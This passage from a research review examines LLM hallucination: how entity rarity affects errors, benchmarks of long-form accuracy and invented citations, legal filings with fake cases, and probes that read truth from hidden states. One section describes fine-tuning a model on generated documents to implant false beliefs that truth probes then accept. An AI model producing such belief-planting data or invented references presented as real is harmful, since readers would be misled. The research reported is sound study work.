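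The two studies disagree about the effect of model size, since Kandpal and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better at rare facts. The disagreement is partly about what counts as rare, as a trivia question with 50 relevant documents may concern something far better known than a random Wikidata entry. Both sets of results are also compatible with slow improvement as models grow, which is clear across BLOOM's range of 560 million to 176 billion weights but barely visible between 6 and 20 billion.

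An entity's rarity affects whether a model can detect an error about it, as well as whether the model makes one. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo falsify true sentences by changing one name, for instance by making a Scottish musician Irish. They then asked it whether each sentence contained misinformation. It detected 58.2% of the false sentences when it reasoned step by step, and did better when the subject and the original name had more page views (a rank correlation of 0.57 over 20 groups of sentences). However, the model wrote these errors on request, and it produced the same wrong name only 3.17% of the time when asked to fill in the missing name normally.

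### Biographies and newer models

Answers to one-word questions are limited evidence of accuracy in long texts, which can mix true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of the share of claims in a text that a reference source supports. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, chosen to vary in nationality, profession and rarity. Human annotators split each biography into short claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The systems scored 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%.

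FActScore measures precision but not recall, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out, so a system can raise its score by making only safe claims. Checking each claim separately can also hide errors. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography that combines the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, a football player and a swimmer. The biography scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim about one man or the other, even though the person it describes doesn't exist.

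Newer models make far fewer errors on FActScore. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of seven models, shows a hallucination rate of 3.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 37.7% for the worst model. With web search, GPT-5's rate falls to 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

These averages do not give separate rates for often and rarely mentioned people, but comparing them with results on LongFact helps. LongFact also asks for long factual texts, and its topics are of a kind that *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes as extensively documented on the web. Without web search, all seven models in OpenAI's chart had higher error rates on FActScore than on either part of LongFact. GPT-5 with reasoning had error rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two parts of LongFact, about a third of its rate on biographies. The tests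 differ in more than how familiar their topics are, so this is only rough evidence that a gap between familiar and unfamiliar topics remains. The comparison also leaves out people like Henrike Vasslund who might have no Wikipedia page.

Error rates have therefore fallen a long way since 2022, but it is less clear that they have stopped depending on how often an entity appears in training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that larger models are better on average, but that failures on rare knowledge persist and are still poorly characterized. This fits Yona and colleagues' argument that models have improved mostly by storing more facts.

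### When frequency favours the wrong answer

Frequency helps a model only if the frequent text is right. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and 700 of them falsely claim that it is. If nothing else distinguishes the pages, a model minimizes its loss by giving the false claim a probability of 70%. Ten times as many pages in the same proportion would only make that estimate more precise. The theorems of Kalai and colleagues do not cover this case.

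TruthfulQA, a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans from the GPT-3 period, consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful, the opposite of the usual effect of size, because a larger model imitates its training text more closely, including common errors. These models had little or no modern post-training, which can teach a model to answer such questions correctly. Because the correct answers are usually well documented too, post-training only has to make the model more likely to give them, which it cannot do for a birthday the model has never stored.

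Strong associations can lead a model to make an error about a famous subject even if no text contains that error. Far more writing about Australia mentions Sydney than Canberra, so a model that relied only on which names occur together would call Sydney the capital. Current models get this right, since many texts state the capital outright. The risk is greater for facts that few texts state. A model that lacks the answer can give a common one instead, as in the habit of answering "red" to questions about colour. Similarly, Chan and colleagues' models treated the more frequently mentioned country as larger before they could use the actual areas.

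### Invented references

An academic reference has a strict form and usually describes a single publication, so a database search can show whether it is real. For example:

> Vasslund, H. (1926). New alpine species of *Grimmia*. *Svensk Botanisk Tidskrift*, 20(3), 211–228.

The reference names a real journal, but the author and the article do not exist. It still has every part a reader expects, including a plausible page range.

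For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of neurocritical care, found rates of 27% for a GPT model and 50% for Grok. Many of the invented references had plausible authors, known journals and consistent volume and page numbers, so readers could tell they were invented only by searching several databases.

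In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested how the topic affects how often GPT-4o invents references. In June 2025 they asked it for literature reviews on major depressive disorder (widely known and heavily studied), binge eating disorder (less so) and body dysmorphic disorder (the least studied). For each disorder they requested a general overview and a specialized review of digital treatments, with at least 20 references each. They searched for every reference in several databases and, if necessary, in the journal issue itself. They counted a reference with a wrong year or page number as real if they could trace it to a publication.

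| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialized review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

GPT-4o invented about 20% of the references overall. The difference between depression and each of the other disorders was statistically significant. The difference between general and specialized reviews was significant only for binge eating disorder.

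Real references were also less accurate on the least studied disorder. For depression, 64% had no errors, compared with 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. (The abstract gives 59% for the last, but the detailed counts add up to 10 of 34.) The most common errors were in the DOI, a code that links to the article online. GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of these led to unrelated articles.

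The experiment had only one review in each of its six conditions. The statistical tests treat the references as independent, but those in the same review come from a single run and may share its faults. Another run might well change a figure like the 46%. Asking for 20 references may also have encouraged GPT-4o to invent some where there was little to cite. Linardon and colleagues mention more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. On that last topic, GPT-4o stopped at 17 references and invented a smaller share than in the general review. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of how often papers appear in the training text from the effect of how many papers exist.

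### HalluHard

Linardon and colleagues' study looked at whether references were real, but a model can also cite a real reference for an invented finding. Fan and colleagues tested for both kinds of failure with HalluHard, a set of 950 questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model reads the answers and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

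For the three subjects other than programming, an automatic judge extracts individual claims, searches the web and reads the cited sources in full, including any PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not exist or does not support it. One hallucinated claim said that SimpleQA, a real test of factual knowledge, covers time-sensitive questions, but the SimpleQA paper specifies that answers should not change over time. For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as a hallucination if it uses a package or function that does not exist.

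The table gives the percentage of hallucinations for two of the strongest models at the start of 2026.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

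The smallest model, GPT-5-nano, averaged 85.1%. Web search lowered both averages, but it did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus 4.5 with programming.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 cited a missing or wrong source for 28.1% of its claims without web search and 6.4% with it. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source that did not support them, which was about 47% without web search and 46% with it. So web search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but almost none of its unsupported details. For Opus 4.5, the share of claims that cited a real but unsupportive source fell from about 45% to 23% with web search.

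Fan and colleagues suspect that frequency explains why models get details wrong more often than references. A paper's title recurs across the web, while its detailed findings may appear only in its full text. With web search, the models also got details wrong because they could not open PDF files from the links they found. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which may explain part of the difference between them.

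Hallucination rates tended to rise over the three turns, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer came up again later, since the model's input includes its earlier answers. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting. Higher settings did not reliably reduce it further, with rates of 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest.

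A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, so these figures are not shares of false statements. The questions are also meant to be hard, and the judge makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from the research questions, its decisions matched those of two human annotators 97.0% of the time for the source but only 87.9% for the content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions.

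### Rare items and invented ones

In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models gave more false answers about obscure real items than about invented ones, and were more likely to decline to answer about the invented ones. The real items were little-known works of art and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the researchers used the same question templates for the works and papers they had made up. If errors simply became more common as frequency fell, models would have done worst on the invented items.

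Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, which makes a guess worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. On this account, a current model might well report having no information on Vasslund, who is invented, and then give a false birthplace for a real botanist with one page on the web. The test had only 50 questions in each category, and made-up titles may sound wrong for reasons unrelated to frequency. Still, the test shows that rarity alone cannot predict hallucination. Whether the model guesses or declines when it lacks a fact also matters, and GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it.

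### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in the case of *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned them, they submitted what looked like copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since 2025. It held 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

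The recent quarters are probably incomplete. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases in the database as of 10 October. By late November the total had grown by 150, but only 117 cases are dated to the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be older cases that Charlotin found later.

The database is also a count of court decisions rather than errors. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits false citations that nobody notices or that a lawyer removes before filing. A case may contain one false citation or dozens. Of the 1,492 US cases that Vaquill examined, 885 involved people representing themselves, who may have little chance to check citations in a legal database.

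An error rate would also need a denominator, such as the number of citations that AI tools have produced for court filings, which nobody knows. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier count of about 955 US cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since 2023, which gives one in 41,000. Most of those 40 million may not have involved AI, and Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the true number of false citations is almost certainly higher. The denominator is also changing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing this fast elsewhere, the number of cases with false citations could rise even as the tools become more accurate.

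Researchers can measure an error rate only by giving a tool a fixed set of questions and checking every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues did this in a 2025 article for specialized legal research tools, which search legal databases before answering, and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The lower rate, about one answer in six, differs from one case in 41,000 mostly because the first figure counts answers and the second counts cases, and neither can be used to estimate the other.

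## Probing a model's internal states for truth

Fan and colleagues found errors by checking a model's text against sources, while other researchers look for signs of error inside the network. For each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. If hidden states differed reliably between true and false claims, a developer could detect a false birthplace in a fluent biography without looking it up. Such a difference would also mean that the network holds information about truth that does not show in the form of its output.

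### Building a truth probe

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to read a person's attributes from a model's hidden states. A truth probe estimates whether a statement is true, and other probes estimate how specific it is. To build a truth probe, researchers first collect simple statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". They run each statement through the model and save the hidden state *h* of its last token at one layer, since only there has the network processed the whole statement. They then fit a formula that turns the hidden state into a probability:

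> *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The product *w* · *h* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, *b* is a constant added to that sum, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the language model, so that *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of hidden states, which researchers call a truth direction. A simpler method sets *w* to the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average of the false ones.

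The last step is to test the probe on statements that were not used to train it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) follows a common procedure of training on 80% of the statements and testing on the other 20%. Of the four types of probe it compares, two linear ones were the most accurate, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model.

Azaria and Mitchell built an early truth probe in 2023. They used a small neural network in place of the formula above, and statements about six topics, including cities and animals. Burns and colleagues had shown in 2022 how to find a probe without any labels. They turned each statement into a pair, *x*⁺ asserting it and *x*⁻ denying it, and looked for the probe with the smallest value of

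> [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes a probe that gives both halves of the pair 50%. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported linear truth directions that carried over from one set of statements to another, including negated statements.

### Why a held-out test is not enough

The held-out test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, so the probe can use any property that correlates with truth throughout that dataset. For example, "Paris is in Japan" is false, and people also rarely write it. A probe that measured only how often such claims occur in text could score almost perfectly on held-out statements about cities.

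The wording of the statements alone does not explain the probes' results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording, and no language model, was close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish translations, it got 49% right. Marks and Tegmark's probes got 97% right on the same transfer, in models with 13 and 70 billion weights. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, their accuracy was 7% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. The probe in the smaller model mislabeled nearly every statement, as it would if it had learned to label a statement true when the bigger number comes first.

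Negation causes a similar reversal. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements they had learned from. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites an explanation from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that hidden states reflect truth along two directions. One, *g*, works the same way for all statements. The other, *q*, changes sign when a statement contains "not". If τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *c* is a constant, the hidden state is roughly

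> *c* + τ(*g* + *q*) for an affirmative statement
>
> *c* + τ(*g* − *q*) for a negated one

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction *w* = *g* + *q*, where *g* is the general truth direction and *q* is the one that changes sign under negation. For negated statements, the probe's average reading for true ones minus its average for false ones is 2(*g* − *q*) · (*g* + *q*) = 2(|*g*|² − |*q*|²). If *q* is longer than *g*, this difference is negative and the probe labels true negated statements false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7 the sign-changing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction only about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more.

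Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection, which including negated statements does not answer. Burns and colleagues' formula rewards a probe for detecting any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Truth is such a property, but being what most people believe comes close enough that a probe can satisfy the formula by detecting that instead.

### Rewording the statements

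In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states still separate true statements from false ones after the statements change form. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them, swapping the true and false labels to match. They trained new probes on each version, so a drop in performance would mean that the hidden states had become harder to separate, rather than that a probe trained on the original statements had failed to generalize.

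They measured how unlike the training text a statement was by its perplexity:

> perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over the tokens)

The training penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token, so a statement has low perplexity when the model assigns its tokens high probability. An analysis of the OLMo models confirmed that statements with lower perplexity contain word sequences that are more common in the training text.

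They compared three methods on ten models from four families: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model whether the statement is true and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC of all three fell as perplexity rose. The same happened on three harder sets of questions, and limiting one of these sets to questions the model answered correctly did not slow the decline. Most models declined at similar rates, but Gemma 3 4B hardly declined, and Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust.

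The neural-network probe, however, worked as well on negated statements as on the originals, so the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found was in the trained probes rather than in the hidden states. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. Subjects with lower initial perplexity were not more robust, which is surprising if frequent exposure makes knowledge more robust.

If a network represented facts independently of form, rewording a statement would not change whether a probe classifies it as true. Haller and colleagues conclude that the underlying knowledge is brittle. They used artificial changes, such as typos and machine translation, because natural paraphrases that keep the meaning are hard to generate automatically. Some of these changes may have damaged the content too, since a typo can make a name unreadable and a machine translation can turn a true statement into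 a false one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe's classifications depend on form, but weaker evidence that the stored facts do.

### Answers a model encodes but does not give

A model might write that Vasslund was born in Malmö while its hidden states point more strongly to Gävle. Orgad and colleagues reported that such mismatches occur, and that information about truth is concentrated in the tokens of the answer.

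One way to measure such hidden knowledge is to score right and wrong answers to a question. A model's knowledge of the question is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This knowledge is external if the scores come from the model's output probabilities, and internal if they come from a probe. In three open-weight models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40% in relative terms. Sometimes the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for economic statistics. A linear formula fitted to predict a few dozen known values from hidden states often gave better estimates than the model's written answers, especially for less common statistics.

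The measured gap between a model's hidden states and its answers depends on what researchers compare the probe with. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) derived a truth direction from 50 questions in each of 12 models with up to 14.8 billion weights. On three multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks, the direction beat the probability the model gave to each answer's text in 34 of 36 cases. But when the model could choose an answer by its letter, the best letter-based method beat the direction in all 36 cases, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. A probe can therefore seem to reveal hidden knowledge when the method used to get the model's answer is poor. This does not refute the results on open questions, which have no letters to choose from.

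A probe may also succeed by detecting that a question is hard. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the hidden state of Llama 2 7B at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, the probe was 84% accurate at predicting whether the answer would be a hallucination. It did not transfer well between tasks. When trained on translation, it was 37.5% accurate on question answering, which is worse than random guessing.

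Simple features of a question can account for much of a probe's accuracy in predicting whether the model's answer is correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the hidden state predicted correct answers at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, such as the category of question, and this difference was within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.004 or less on a test of whether an identifier exists, where the output signals alone were already close to the maximum, and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.

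Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, separated a question's difficulty from a model's own state of knowledge. They used one model's hidden states to predict whether a second model would answer the same question correctly. On full test sets, this worked about as well as using the second model's own hidden states. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one would fail was usually a sign that the other would too.

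A second comparison used only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5%, but had no advantage on mathematics. The advantage on facts grew from the early and middle layers onwards, where a network retrieves what it has stored. This is good evidence that hidden states contain some information about a model's own recall, but most of what a probe uses can also be found in the hidden states of any similar model that processes the question.

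Models also answer questions wrongly when they can state the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions in which a model must choose between two scientists. In 76% of cases, a version of Claude correctly answered separate questions about both of the decisive facts, but it chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. The model failed to use the facts together, and a probe for stored knowledge would not reveal that failure.

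### Errors that come from recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. A probe that relied on this signal would detect answers made up from nothing but miss errors that come from real associations.

Suppose a model must complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" and has no information about her. It might write "Portland", as it might for many other names. If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the error has a different source. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, where he taught law and began his political career. The same association that gives a wrong birthplace would give a right answer about where he taught. (Cheang and colleagues illustrate the right answer with a sentence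 saying that Obama studied in Chicago. He in fact studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

To sort real errors into these two kinds, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 prompts about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. LLaMA answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they ran the prompt again but blocked attention from the last token to the person's name, so that information about the person could not reach the point where the model predicts the answer. They then compared the output probabilities without the block, *P*, and with it, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

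> JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the average of log(*P*/*M*) over outputs drawn from *P*. The divergence is zero if the block makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. A large value means the answer depended on the name.

An error counts as an *associated hallucination* if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, like Chicago for Obama, and as an *unassociated hallucination* if it is below, like Portland for Brenda Johnston. LLaMA produced 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

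Associated errors looked much like right answers inside the network. In both cases, corrupting the hidden states of the name or the last token changed the output strongly, at similar layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. By layer 25, the last-token hidden states of different prompts had moved far apart, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among right answers and among associated errors. Among unassociated errors it was still about 0.5. Little information about the person had reached the last token, so its hidden states mostly reflected the wording of the prompt, which is the same for everyone.

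The next table gives the AUROC of five methods for telling LLaMA's errors from its right answers.

| Information used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Person's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

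Asking the model several times and checking whether its answers agree gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.84.

Associated errors are more common for well-known people. For the least popular of three groups, LLaMA answered 5% of the prompts correctly, with associated errors on 1% and unassociated errors on 94%. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. A model makes fewer errors about famous people, but a larger share of those errors is hard to detect.

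Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong, while keeping 1,000 right answers unchanged. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new prompts that lead to such errors. It also refused 28% of the prompts that lead to associated errors and 29.5% of those it used to answer correctly. It had learned to refuse when it had little information about a person, and so treated associated errors almost like right answers. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that lead to them.

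Part of the contrast follows from the method. The study classes errors as unassociated when blocking attention shows that they depend less on the name than right answers do, so a detector based on attention should find them easily. The study also chose an average as the threshold, so many right answers fall below it, and some "unassociated" errors depend on the name as much as those right answers do. The results for page views and for the hidden states of the name show the same contrast and depend less directly on the selection. An AUROC of 0.69 could also reflect a weak signal that separates associated errors from right answers. The study covers four kinds of fact about people, short answers and two small models, so it does not establish how large the contrast would be in a current assistant that reasons before answering.

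### Familiar names and missing facts

Ferrando and colleagues found directions in hidden states that indicate whether a model has information about the person or thing a prompt names. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that changing these directions changes whether the model answers or declines.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and a familiar name activates "known entity" features that suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

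A familiar name can suppress a model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the particular fact it needs. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, and the model then produced the most plausible title it had. This mechanism fits Fan and colleagues' explanation of why models gave more false answers about obscure real works than about invented ones.

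It also helps explain the refusal experiment. When a developer trains a model to decline unanswerable questions, the training examples are mostly about unfamiliar names. The model can easily learn from these examples to rely on familiarity, which is the wrong signal for a question about Obama's birthplace.

### Flagging invented details in long texts

Most probes judge one short statement or answer, but a biography contains dozens of claims. Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score every token as the model writes. They had models write long answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and publications. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and marked it as supported or not. The team used these labels to train a linear probe on hidden states near the last layer. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because often only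 one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small adjustments to the model's weights reached 0.90. A method that samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ reached only 0.71. At a threshold where the better probe wrongly flags 10% of the supported details, it catches 72% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 supported details and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 8 supported details and 14 invented ones.

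The labels contain errors too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Stopping an answer whenever a score gets too high makes the remaining answers more accurate, but a worthwhile reduction in errors currently means losing about half of the right answers too.

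Probes built on one model also worked on text written by another, with AUROCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. The probes therefore do not depend on information found only in the writing model's internal states. Ashuach and colleagues' comparison likewise shows that a second model processing the finished text can do nearly as well. Probes on larger models detected errors better, which suggests that they rely partly on information stored in the detecting model. Errors in text from larger models were harder to detect.

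Obeso and colleagues designed the probes to find details that do not exist, but they point out that many errors connect real things wrongly. For example, "Obama was born in Chicago" wrongly links a real person to a real city. The wrong detail in such an error is often one associated with the subject, as Chicago is with Obama, so the details the probes are least suited to find probably also look the most like recall.

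### Recall, familiarity, plausibility or truth

A model has no access to the world beyond its data, so a probe can at best show what that data supports. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by teaching Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 generated news articles, textbooks and other documents that treated a claim as true. Truth probes trained on unrelated general knowledge then mostly classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Persuasive prompts asserting the false claims had a similar effect on the probes.

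They also trained a stricter probe to find any direction that separates taught falsehoods from real facts. It identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. The probe had learned partly from the style of the generated documents, picking up on how normal a text seemed. Those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

If truth probes detected only plausibility, they should score an outdated theory higher than a claim that nobody ever believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They wrote false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether, and others that the same person would have rejected. The truth probe scored the accepted falsehoods slightly lower on average (−1.10) than the rejected ones (−0.97),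 while statements that were accepted then and are still true averaged +0.41. Another probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95% accuracy, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003).

The near-zero similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both kinds of statement are false and a truth direction would not help a probe separate them. The truth probe's scores are more informative. They show that it did not score statements as true merely because people in a particular era believed them. They do not rule out that the probe tracks plausibility by present-day standards, since modern text describes the ether as a discarded idea. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is.

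The same study suggests that a probe does not simply repeat what the model writes. After fine-tuning on answers in the voice of people such as Darwin, the model readily spoke as them, but the probe's scores for the false beliefs of their time moved only 5% of the way from false to true. Other results suggest that probes do track the model's answers. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe's reading in Qwen2.5-7B changed with whichever answer the model kept after the user replied. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that the truth direction reflected the model's choice of answer on the three knowledge benchmarks.

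TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, was an exception. Its direction outperformed the model's output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, and was nearly perpendicular to the directions from the other benchmarks. Some of these models apparently encoded information that a popular belief is false but did not use it in their answers. But if truth about misconceptions and truth about ordinary knowledge lie along different directions, no single direction represents truth in general.

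For simple statements about well-documented facts, probes detect something close to truth as the training text presents it. They detect more than wording or the beliefs of a particular era, though how normal a statement seems also affects the result. For answers that a model produces from memory, the evidence suggests that probes detect recall and familiarity. Hidden states show fairly well whether the model has information about Henrike Vasslund, but much less well whether it has used the right information about Obama.

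The experiments show that a false answer can resemble a true one inside the network as well as in the text, and that this happens most with the people models have learned the most about. They do not establish that a network stores facts separately from form, because a probe shows that hidden states contain some information but not which weights supplied it.

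## Specific claims against generic ones

A model may have learned only part of a fact, such as the year someone was born but not the day. Level of detail is part of form, and biographies usually give a full date, so a model that follows the genre will write a day and a month even if it has stored only the year. Giving only "1887" would be less typical but more likely to be true. Researchers have used choices like this to test whether a model adapts the form of its output to what it has stored.

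### Why detail adds risk

If one claim implies another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. Anyone born on 14 March 1879, as Albert Einstein was, was also born in March 1879 and in 1879, so

> *P*(14 March 1879) ≤ *P*(March 1879) ≤ *P*(1879) ≤ *P*(the 1870s)

A specific claim can be much less probable than a generic one. If a model assigns a probability of 100% to Henrike Vasslund having been born in 1887 but has no information about the day, the probability of "14 March 1887" is about 0.3%.

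A speaker who always chose the most probable claim would say almost nothing. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow several maxims, two of which conflict here. Quantity is to be as informative as the conversation requires, and Quality is to say only what one has grounds for. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) use "Gricean retreat" to mean moving to a more general claim when unsure, as a cooperative speaker does. For example, someone who has barely heard of the cyclist Allan Peiper can still call him an Australian or a cyclist.

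### Measuring confidence in a claim

To switch from specific claims to generic ones at the right moment, a model needs some measure of confidence in each claim. The simplest is token probability, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But one answer can have many wordings, and the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The confidence is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

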